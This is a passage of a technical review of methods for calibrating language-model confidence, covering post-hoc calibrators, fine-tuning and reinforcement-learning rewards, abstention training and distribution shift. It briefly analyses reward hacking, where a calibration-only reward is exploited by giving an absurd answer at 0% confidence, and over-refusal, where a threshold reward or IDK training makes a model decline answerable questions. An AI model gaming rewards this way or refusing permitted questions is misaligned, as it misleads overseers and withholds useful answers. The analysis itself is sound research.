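| BASC with a trained score, 2 replies per training question | 0.083 | 0.685 |
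| BASC with a trained score, 5 replies per training question | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| The same procedure with correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 samples for each new question | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Recalibrating token probabilities removed about two-thirds of the calibration error but did not improve discrimination. AUROC fell slightly, which can happen because the steps in the recalibration function give some answers the same confidence. The trained score ranked answers better, and sampling 100 times for every new question ranked them much better still. A function given only one reply therefore recovers only part of the information in the disagreement among the model's samples.

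Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough questions, BASC's confidence will match the sampled-answer confidence on average. Whether it matches accuracy is another matter. For answers with a corrected confidence of $C$,

$$|\text{accuracy} - C| \le |\text{agreement} - C| + |\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement}|$$

Adding calibration questions shrinks the first term on the right but not the second, which is large when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. BASC's average ECE on token probabilities was 0.045 for mathematics and 0.094 for science and trivia. Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse if a reward for right answers pushed a model to answer each question the same way every time. Every pair of replies would then match, and BASC would assign a confidence of 1 to right and wrong answers alike.

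## Training a model to state its confidence

Post-hoc calibrators correct a confidence score that is separate from the reply, but most chatbot users see only the reply. Developers can also train the model to state its confidence more accurately, either by fine-tuning it on suitable examples or by rewarding accurate confidence during reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning on sampled confidence

Supervised fine-tuning needs example replies that already state the right confidence, which text by human writers can't supply. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) built these examples from the model's own answers. They asked a model each of 20,000 questions 100 times and counted how often each answer came up. Then they used isotonic regression to map these frequencies to the share of answers that were right, and expressed that share as one of five phrases, from "very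 low confidence" to "very high confidence", each covering a fifth of the scale.

Suppose the model gives the same answer in 90 of 100 samples, but answers it gives that often are right only 70% of the time. The correction maps 0.9 to 0.7, and the training example is the answer followed by "high confidence". After fine-tuning, the model states its confidence in a single reply.

Hager and colleagues tried this on MMLU and on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. The table compares the trained models with the same models before training, when a prompt simply asked for their confidence:

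| Model and test | Before: AUROC, accuracy | After: AUROC, accuracy | After: accuracy at "high" or "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587, 63.7% | 0.693, 60.1% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.548, 61.3% | 0.743, 53.2% | 75.9% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539, 72.1% | 0.632, 71.2% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545, 68.5% | 0.784, 65.3% | 83.3% |

AUROC rose in all four cases and exceeded the 0.60 to 0.67 obtained by sampling 20 answers to each test question and grouping them by meaning. This comparison somewhat favors the trained models, because Hager and colleagues sorted every method's scores into five levels, which discards detail from finer-grained scores. They did not report ECE because the five phrases have no obvious numerical values.

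Accuracy fell by 1 to 8 percentage points. The prompt may explain some of the drop, because the untrained models scored lower on MMLU than the trained ones when the prompt didn't include a request for confidence. Wrong answers in the training data may also have contributed. A model needs some of them to learn when to write "low confidence", but it also learns to give wrong answers. In an experiment with the smaller T5-Large, raising the number of wrong answers per question from zero to three increased AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 and reduced accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. The main experiments used at most one wrong answer per question.

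Without the correction against right answers, Llama-3B's AUROC on SocialIQA was 0.680 instead of 0.784. The correction uses an isotonic function, which never reverses the order of two answers, so the gain probably comes from how the frequencies are divided into five levels. An overconfident model's raw frequencies would mostly fall in the top level, and the correction spreads them across the levels.

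### Matching the model's own variability or matching the truth

A developer can also train a model to state its confidence without using the right answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models to hedge according to how much their own answers vary. For each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, they drew ten answers and compared each one with the other nine. If five of the nine did not contradict it, its confidence was 5/9, or 0.56. They then chose a hedge, in this case "likely", from a table based on studies of how people understand such words, and used another language model to work it into the sentence.

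They call the goal *faithfulness*. For a single answer, the score is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

where $C$ is the share of sampled answers that don't contradict it and $D$ is how certain the wording sounds, as judged by GPT-5. They averaged $F$ within ten bands of $C$ and then across the bands. A model that always sounds certain has $D = 1$, so its score in each band equals $C$ and its average is about 0.5.

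Before fine-tuning, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA, and asking them to express uncertainty raised this only to 0.55–0.59. After fine-tuning, Tülu 3 8B scored 0.71, OLMo 2 7B 0.79 and OLMo 2 13B 0.78. OLMo 2 13B's accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. The result did not depend on the exact hedges used, since a different set gave 0.80.

Faithful tuning can leave a model poorly calibrated, because it matches the model's stated confidence to the consistency of its answers rather than their accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, faithful tuning teaches it to call that answer "certain". Eikema and colleagues accept this because they think earlier training should make the answers correct, and their method should only report how consistent they are. Uncertainty Distillation would instead label the answer according to how often unanimous answers are right.

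How much the difference matters depends on the model. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' sampled-answer confidence is usually calibrated on short answers, so faithful hedges would be roughly calibrated too. After post-training, this confidence is mostly too high, so faithful hedges would also be overconfident.

The choice of words can also mislead readers. When a model spreads its answers over many names, each name has low confidence, and the table assigns it "impossible" or "almost impossible". More than half of the tuned OLMo 2 13B's answers on PopQA carried one of these two hedges. "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*" sounds as if the model knows that someone else did, so "I don't know" would describe the model's state better.

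### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example replies with the right confidence in them. It needs a reward that is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyzes what could be wrong, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

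$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of that single answer.

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1.0 gives 0.2. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.6 whatever confidence the model stated.

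With the best possible confidence, the expected reward is $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness term, the expected reward would be at most $-p(1-p)$, which is 0 whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model could then get a perfect score by deliberately giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone can be exploited this way.

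The two terms also need the right weights. If the squared error counts double, an answer with a 0.4 chance of being right earns at most 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, and the absurd answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0, is better. More generally, let $S(q, c)$ be any proper loss for the confidence and $\lambda$ the reward for a right answer. Damani and colleagues prove that more accurate answers always earn at least as much if and only if

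$$S(p, 1) - S(p, 0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

For the squared error, the left side is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, so $\lambda = 1$ is just enough. For the logarithmic loss, the left side is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite reward is enough. With $\lambda = 1$ and the logarithmic loss, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns at most −0.07. The absurd answer earns more whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

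### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. RLVR in the table is the same training with a reward for right answers only:

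| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLVR, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. It improved discrimination less. Assigning 62% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.235, not far above RLCR's 0.21, and the RLVR model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did.

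Most of the gain came from the reward, not from the written analysis of possible mistakes. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. RLCR also made the model's confidence in competing answers more coherent. On HotpotQA, its confidence in different answers to the same question added up to about 1.

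The results on mathematics were weaker. Ordinary RLVR had an ECE of 0.26, and both RLCR and the separate classifier reduced it to 0.10, but RLCR's AUROC was only 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the classifier. RLCR also reached 0.78 after brief SFT on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This suggests the reward alone had not led the model to its best policy.

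### Getting the model to try lower confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states the value $c_i$, $u_i$ the average reward for doing so and $J$ the average reward over all values, training changes the score behind $c_i$ in proportion to

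$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training barely reinforces a confidence value that the model almost never states, even if that value is well calibrated. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time on a type of question, and it states 0.95 in 99% of its replies and 0.3 in the other 1%. The average calibration reward is −0.63 for 0.95 and −0.21 for 0.3. The push toward 0.3 is the difference between these rewards multiplied by the frequencies of both values, or about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.106, which is 25 times as large. When the model states 0.3 only 1% of the time and training samples eight replies per question, 92% of the groups contain no 0.3 to compare with 0.95.

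Wang and colleagues add a round of SFT, called CalibSFT, to widen the range before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 replies to each training question and replace the confidence in each reply with

$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{success rate on the question}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{1 if this reply is right, 0 if wrong})$$

On a question the model solves 60% of the time, right replies get a target confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so a model that can't tell its right replies from its wrong ones still does best by stating 0.6. Because the model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time, 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues draw an equal number of replies for each target value. They train the model on the confidence statement in every reply, but on the reasoning and answer only when the answer is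 right, to avoid the problem that Hager and colleagues had with wrong answers.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics tests:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 |

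CalibSFT alone lowered ECE as much as RLCR did, and the two together did better than either alone. CalibSFT also improved all four of the other reinforcement learning methods in the study, raising AUROC by 5 to 11 points.

The effect of RLCR on discrimination is less clear. Wang and colleagues report that ECE fell during RLCR training but AUROC did not rise, because the model only moved probability among a few high confidence values. On the tests, however, RLCR's AUROC was well above the starting model's. Only one of the five methods, C3RL, ended below the starting model, with an AUROC of 0.684. A narrow range of stated values therefore limits how much reinforcement learning can improve discrimination, but doesn't usually make it worse.

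A similar obstacle affects token-probability confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models to choose between fixed options after reasoning. The reasoning determines the choice before the model writes it, so the choice gets a probability near 1 whether it is right or wrong. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the model produces no well-calibrated replies for GRPO to reinforce, so they add a calibration term to GRPO that acts directly on the probability of the chosen option. The model does not have to write a confidence, which suits systems that process many short decisions.

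The term lowered ECE by up to 9 percentage points while matching the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, but ECE could still be lower. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model had an ECE of 0.244 after ordinary GRPO and 0.074 after SFT on the correct options, though the SFT model was 5 points less accurate because it had been trained to answer without reasoning.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model starts on a problem, it can only estimate how likely it is to solve it. After writing a solution, it can also judge whether that solution is correct. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that earlier methods use a single number for both estimates. They train the model to state its confidence once before it writes a solution and again afterwards.

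The confidence a model states before reasoning and the confidence it states after answering have different targets. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts. The target for the confidence before reasoning is the success rate, 0.75, in all eight replies. The target for the confidence after the answer is 1 in the six correct replies and 0 in the two wrong ones. The choice of target matters more after the answer, because a target of 0.75 for every reply would teach the model to ignore any mistakes it can spot in its own work. Before reasoning, training on individual outcomes would lead to the same best confidence as training on the success rate, only with more noise.

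GRPO compares replies to the same question, so if all eight replies begin by stating a confidence of 0.9, they get the same penalty and the model learns nothing from it. Finlay and colleagues therefore first train only the confidence stated before reasoning, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 with a 30-billion-parameter one. They then add rewards for the right answer and for the confidence stated later.

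They compared this with simplified versions of earlier methods, using the same training data and test of 1,000 mathematics problems. Where the model states two figures, the scores are for the later one:

| When the model states confidence | Target | 7B: ECE, AUROC | 30B: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the answer | None (RLVR) | 0.211, 0.502 | 0.162, 0.528 |
| After the answer | Whether this answer is right (RLCR) | 0.092, 0.753 | 0.029, 0.807 |
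| After the answer | Success rate | 0.079, 0.793 | 0.039, 0.787 |
| After the answer | Average of the two | 0.059, 0.780 | 0.027, 0.811 |
| Before reasoning | Success rate | 0.070, 0.681 | 0.023, 0.508 |
| Both | Success rate before, this answer after (CALIBER) | 0.028, 0.806 | 0.022, 0.797 |
| Both | The same targets, swapped | 0.024, 0.790 | 0.087, 0.739 |

CALIBER clearly helped the smaller model. For the larger one, most methods removed nearly all of the calibration error, and CALIBER's AUROC was slightly below RLCR's. The 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had a low ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC of 0.508 suggests that it gave nearly the same confidence for every problem. Accuracy differed by only about 2 points across the methods at each size.

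The swapped version most directly tests whether matching targets to positions helps, and the results are mixed. At 7 billion parameters it did as well as CALIBER, so the gain there may come from asking twice or from the long first stage. At 30 billion it did much worse, but its first stage apparently lasted 400 steps and CALIBER's only 100. Finlay and colleagues also used ECE and AUROC on the test problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, so all of these figures are somewhat too favorable.

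### A separate network for confidence

RLCR trains one set of weights to improve both answers and confidence, so progress on one could interfere with the other. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with CoCal, which does not change the language model's training. During ordinary GRPO, the model writes many solutions and a checker marks each one right or wrong. CoCal saves the model's internal state for each solution and trains a small four-layer network to predict the mark from that state, with squared error as the loss.

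They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five sets of competition problems. DCPO in the table is a variant of RLCR that applies the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, stated confidence | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
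| GRPO, network trained on new samples afterwards | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| GRPO with CoCal | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |

CoCal's confidence was only slightly better calibrated than RLCR's, but its accuracy was 9.9 points higher. Ni and colleagues take this as evidence that training answers and confidence in the same weights damages the answers. Other studies did not find such damage on questions like those used in training. RLCR's accuracy was within a point of ordinary reinforcement learning's in the experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Finlay and colleagues. It was about a point higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's in those by Wang and colleagues, who used the same starting model and the same collection of training problems as Ni and colleagues. The loss therefore seems to depend on the details of training and is not an unavoidable effect of the reward.

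The network trained alongside the model also did better than one trained afterwards on new samples from the finished model. This may be because the model made more mistakes early in training, which gave the first network more examples of them.

A drawback of CoCal for stated confidence is that it produces a number outside the reply and leaves the model's own statements as overconfident as before. A developer could show the number to users or insert it into the text, but only with access to the model's internal states.

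### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Some developers want the model to output "I don't know" instead of a percentage. Training for this may make the model refuse questions it could have answered.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* estimates what a model knows by sampling five answers to each training question. If all five are wrong, the model is trained to give the right answer followed by an IDK token. Each example gets the weight $(5s + 1)/6$, where $s$ is the share of the five answers that were right. A fact the model never gets right therefore counts one-sixth as much as one it always gets right, which reduces the pressure to state facts the model doesn't know.

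The paper compares the method with R-Tuning, an earlier one that divides training questions into known and unknown. The share of right answers that carried a needless IDK token was much lower with the new method. The last column of the table, which follows from the paper's accuracy and precision figures, shows what this cost:

| Test | Method | Right answers marked IDK | Wrong answers marked IDK |
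|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | R-Tuning | 50.2% | 90% |
| HaluEval | Knowledge-weighted | 11.4% | 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75.3% | 90% |
| MedQA | Knowledge-weighted | 21.6% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44.4% | 74% |
| SciQ | Knowledge-weighted | 3.7% | 22% |

The new method marks far fewer answers, both right and wrong. On MedQA it also separates right from wrong answers better, but on SciQ it fails to mark more than three-quarters of the wrong ones. Much of the difference between the methods therefore comes from how readily each leads the model to say "I don't know", and the better setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

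A reward can make that choice explicit. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, put a threshold $\tau$ in the prompt and score each reply as

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \tau & \text{for a right answer} \\ -\tau & \text{for a wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{for "I don't know"} \end{cases}$$

An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p - \tau$, which is positive only when $p$ is above the threshold $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.75$, a right answer earns 0.25 and a wrong one loses 0.75. Under an ordinary reward, a wrong answer and a refusal both earn 0, so guessing never does worse than refusing.

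The same formula shows how a model can end up refusing every question. Suppose it is right 60% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are right. At a threshold of 0.75, each answer scores 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15 on average, so the best policy is never to answer. Lowering the penalty enough would make the model answer again, but 40% of its answers would still be wrong. It can answer the questions it knows and refuse the rest only if it gets better at discriminating between its right and wrong answers.

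Experiments by Terven and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained Qwen3-14B with four versions of this reward on trivia questions and found no consistent gains, though each run used only 504 questions. They also trained a separate adapter to judge the model's answers, using 8,000 answers marked right or wrong and leaving the model itself unchanged. The baseline was the model's own probability that its answer was true, corrected with Platt scaling. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions answered rose from 20.2% with the baseline to 30.9% with the adapter, while the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

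## Which corrections hold when the questions or the model change

Most low calibration errors reported so far come from tests on the kind of question that developers used for fitting or training. Once a model is in use, people may ask about new subjects or events more recent than the training data, or use a new language or answer format. The developer may also replace the model with a newer version and keep the old correction.

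### Easy questions and hard ones

A calibrator can fail on harder questions even if the model separates right answers from wrong ones just as well as before. Suppose a model gives high raw confidence to 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and low confidence to the rest. A developer fits a calibrator on 1,000 easy questions, of which the model gets 800 right. Users then ask 1,000 hard questions, of which it gets 300 right:

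| Raw confidence | Easy: right answers | Calibrator's output | Hard: right answers | Hard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 720 of 780 | 0.92 | 270 of 480 | 56% |
| Low | 80 of 220 | 0.36 | 30 of 520 | 6% |

The calibrator is exact on the easy questions but has an ECE of 0.33 on the hard ones, although AUROC is 0.80 on both sets. The only difference is that the model makes more mistakes on the hard questions, so more of its high-confidence answers are wrong.

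In this special case, the developer can repair the calibrator by adjusting for accuracy. If the model's accuracy changes from $A$ to $A'$, the right confidence $c'$ follows from the old output $c$:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{A'/(1-A')}{A/(1-A)}$$

For the high-confidence answers, the odds fall from 12 to about 1.29, which is a probability of 0.56. This adjustment is not enough when the change also makes the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

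In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on the harder ARC-Challenge. Accuracy fell from 93% to 80%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.065 to 0.183. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, average confidence fell only from about 99% to 98%.

Calibration is often best early in fine-tuning, so their method saves an early version of the model and penalizes the final one for moving away from that version's predictions. This lowered ECE to 0.017 on ARC-Easy, to 0.093 on ARC-Challenge, and from 0.254 to 0.125 on CommonsenseQA. The method therefore removed about half of the error on the new questions, though accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 2 points. Fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge itself with the same method gave an ECE of 0.036, so much of the remaining error came from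 the change of questions.

### From mathematics to facts

Reinforcement learning for stated confidence often uses mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers. Finlay and colleagues trained CALIBER, which states its confidence before and after reasoning, only on mathematics. They then tested it on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The accuracy figures are for CALIBER, and the others are the ECE of RLVR, RLCR and CALIBER, in that order:

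| Test | 7B: accuracy | 7B: ECE | 30B: accuracy | 30B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.211, 0.092, 0.028 | 82% | 0.162, 0.029, 0.022 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.609, 0.149, 0.093 | 58% | 0.400, 0.130, 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.317, 0.161, 0.082 | 57% | 0.418, 0.144, 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.789, 0.546, 0.296 | 5% | 0.942, 0.437, 0.399 |

Rewarding accurate confidence on mathematics clearly helped on other subjects. Finlay and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint using the mathematics test, so that choice does not inflate the results on the other three tests.

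SimpleQA is the extreme case. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, an ECE of 0.296 at 5% accuracy means an average confidence of about 35%. CALIBER's Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.163 for the smaller model and 0.214 for the larger. A constant confidence of 5% would have given a Brier score of about 0.05, though a developer would need to know the accuracy in advance to choose that value.

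Even the smaller model's fairly low ECE on GPQA has little practical value, because the model's AUROC was 0.585 and its Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have received by giving 38% confidence on every question. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.809, within 0.01 of its AUROC on mathematics.

The test of swapped targets gave mixed results on mathematics, but on all three new question sets CALIBER had a lower ECE than the swapped version at both model sizes. The comparison at 7 billion parameters is fairer because both versions had a first stage of 400 steps. On SimpleQA, CALIBER's ECE was 0.296 and the swapped version's was 0.529. Finlay and colleagues suggest that predicting success before reasoning teaches a model to recognize difficult subjects and formats, but they did not test this.

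Ni and colleagues made a similar move from mathematics to five sets of factual questions, on which Qwen3-8B was right about 31% of the time. CoCal, their separate confidence network, kept its calibration much better than methods that train the model to state a number:

| Method | ECE on mathematics | ECE on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.354 |
| DCPO | 0.139 | 0.483 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.129 | 0.322 |
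| Same network, trained after reinforcement learning | 0.120 | 0.176 |
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.104 |

The methods in the last two rows use a cautious training target. A wrong answer gets 0, and a right one gets the model's success rate on that question instead of 1. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, the average target is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below its accuracy. This underconfidence probably helps when the questions get harder. It can't explain the whole result, because the network trained afterwards had the same targets and did worse. The rest may again be due to CoCal training on a wider range of the model's mistakes.

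Calibration also varied between question sets, which the average doesn't show. CoCal was slightly overconfident on SQuAD, with an average confidence of 35% and an accuracy of 32%. It was underconfident on WebQuestions, with an average confidence of 44% and an accuracy of 57%. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, fell for every trained method. It dropped from 0.896 to 0.726 for the version of CoCal trained on plain right-or-wrong labels, and from 0.857 to 0.666 for RLCR.

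### Refitting on the new questions

Jin and colleagues compared old and new temperatures directly. They tested four post-trained models on multiple-choice questions, with a temperature fitted either on those questions or outside them. They also tested CALM, a fine-tuning method that adjusts temperature-like settings during training to keep the model's predictions from becoming too concentrated. In the last column, CALM trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions:

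| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted on other data | Temperature fitted on this kind of question | CALM trained on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

A temperature fitted on a different kind of question left two of the four models worse calibrated than they were without correction. CALM improved calibration in all four, but it reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. A temperature fitted on the same kind of question as the test gave the lowest ECE for all four models, without changing any answers. CALM is therefore most useful to developers who have no labelled examples of the questions their users will ask.

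CALM's results on Llama and Mistral also varied between training runs. Both models had a higher ECE when CALM trained on the multiple-choice questions themselves (0.175 and 0.253) than when it trained on Alpaca. A change of questions would normally raise ECE, so the size of CALM's advantage on new questions is uncertain.

Jin and colleagues ran a second test with free-form answers, training on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA, and measured sampled-answer confidence. CALM lowered average ECE from 0.085 without correction to 0.067. Nearly all of that improvement came from two of the four models, Vicuna and Mistral.

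Label smoothing, which had worked well for SFT in earlier experiments, failed badly in this test. Its average ECE was 0.646, and for Vicuna it was 1.0, which is possible only when a model is fully confident and always wrong. The problem may be one training recipe rather than label smoothing in general. On multiple-choice questions like those used in training, label smoothing gave Llama an ECE of 0.050. Sampled answers can agree perfectly because a model has broken down, so developers should check accuracy and read some replies after any such training.

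Refitting may not take many labelled examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practical guide to fast decision models, credits Li and Yang with showing that 50 labelled examples from the new questions can restore most of the lost calibration. The guide explains that a model's ranking of its answers often carries over to new questions even when its confidence figures do not.

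In the earlier example, which is that favorable case, suppose the model's true accuracy on the hard questions is 30%. An estimate from 50 labeled answers will usually fall between about 17% and 43%, which puts the adjusted confidence for the high group between 0.39 and 0.69. The right value is 0.56, so even the ends of that range are much closer than the old calibrator's 0.92. The same sample would be too small to correct an error of 5 percentage points reliably. On Ni and colleagues' factual questions, the ranking did not carry over well, which would limit a simple calibrator however many labels were used.

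### New languages and question sets without labels

BASC fits its correction to agreement between pairs of answers, so it needs no labels. Zollo and colleagues tested it on three kinds of change. For languages, they divided mathematics problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance, and fitted on one group and tested on the other. They also moved between two mathematics sets and among three sets of science and trivia questions. The table gives average ECEs:

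| Confidence score | Mathematics: same set, other set | Science and trivia: same set, other set | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.102, 0.101 | 0.293, 0.290 | 0.135 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.045, 0.140 | 0.094, 0.180 | 0.081 |
| BASC with a trained score | 0.046, 0.095 | 0.119, 0.157 | 0.076 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.037, 0.035 | 0.144, 0.141 | 0.045 |

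When BASC learned its correction to token probabilities on one mathematics set and applied it to the other, it did worse than no correction. The relation between token probability and agreement must differ between the two sets. The version that learns a score from the model's internal state transferred better, though its advantage over raw token probability on mathematics nearly disappeared.

Agreement among 100 samples still worked equally well on every kind of question where it had worked well before, because it involves no fitted function that could become outdated. But it needs 100 replies to each new question. A developer who can collect unlabelled questions from users can use less compute by refitting BASC on those questions with two replies each.

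The language results are encouraging, but all eight languages tested (English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian) have a great deal of text online. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* fitted Platt scaling separately for each African language, so it doesn't show how well a calibrator fitted on English would work in Hausa or Yoruba.

### Events after the training data ends

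A model cannot have memorized the outcome of an event that took place after its training data ended. Nel (2025) used this fact in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* to build KalshiBench from questions on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Five models forecast the answers to 300 questions about sports, politics, entertainment and other subjects. The questions closed in October and November 2025, and the answer to 40% of them was "yes".

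Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.120, while the other four ranged from 0.284 to 0.395. It also had the lowest Brier score, at 0.227, compared with 0.339 to 0.433 for the others. Always forecasting a 40% chance of "yes" would give a Brier score of 0.24.

The figures for the other four models probably make them look worse than they are. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes", but it also told models that answers given with 70% confidence should be correct about 70% of the time. A model could easily give its confidence in its own answer instead, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done. It gave a figure of at least 50% on all but one question, and 65% of its answers were right. If it had answered "yes" to all of those questions, only about 40% of its answers would have been right.

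Two of Nel's figures conflict for the same reason. For GPT-5.2's forecasts above 90%, one table gives an accuracy of 34%, which is the share of questions that resolved "yes". Another gives an error rate of 28% for the model's actual answers, so about 72% of them were right. The model is still overconfident at 72%, but far less than the 34% figure suggests. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B conflict in a similar way, but those for Claude hardly do.

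A comparison of average confidence in the chosen answer with accuracy avoids most of this problem, because it treats a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no":

| Model | Reported ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
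| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were overconfident, Claude the least. GPT-5.2, which used by far the most reasoning, no longer stands out from the others, so these results give little support to Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning worsens calibration.

KalshiBench also has no matching questions from before the cutoff, so it can't be used to measure how much worse the models' calibration is after it. Nel did not try to correct the forecasts. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Forecasts pose a separate problem for a calibrator fitted on trivia, because it is fitted to how often the model lacks a known fact. Nobody knows the outcome of next month's election, so the same raw confidence may correspond to a different chance of being right.

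### A new version of the model

A correction can also go out of date because the model learns. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this on checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Olmo 3 and Marin, two families of open models. For Olmo 3, they trained small adapters to state confidence, using checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through pretraining, then attached the adapters to checkpoints between 40% and 100%. For Marin, they trained on the first three available checkpoints and tested on the last three.

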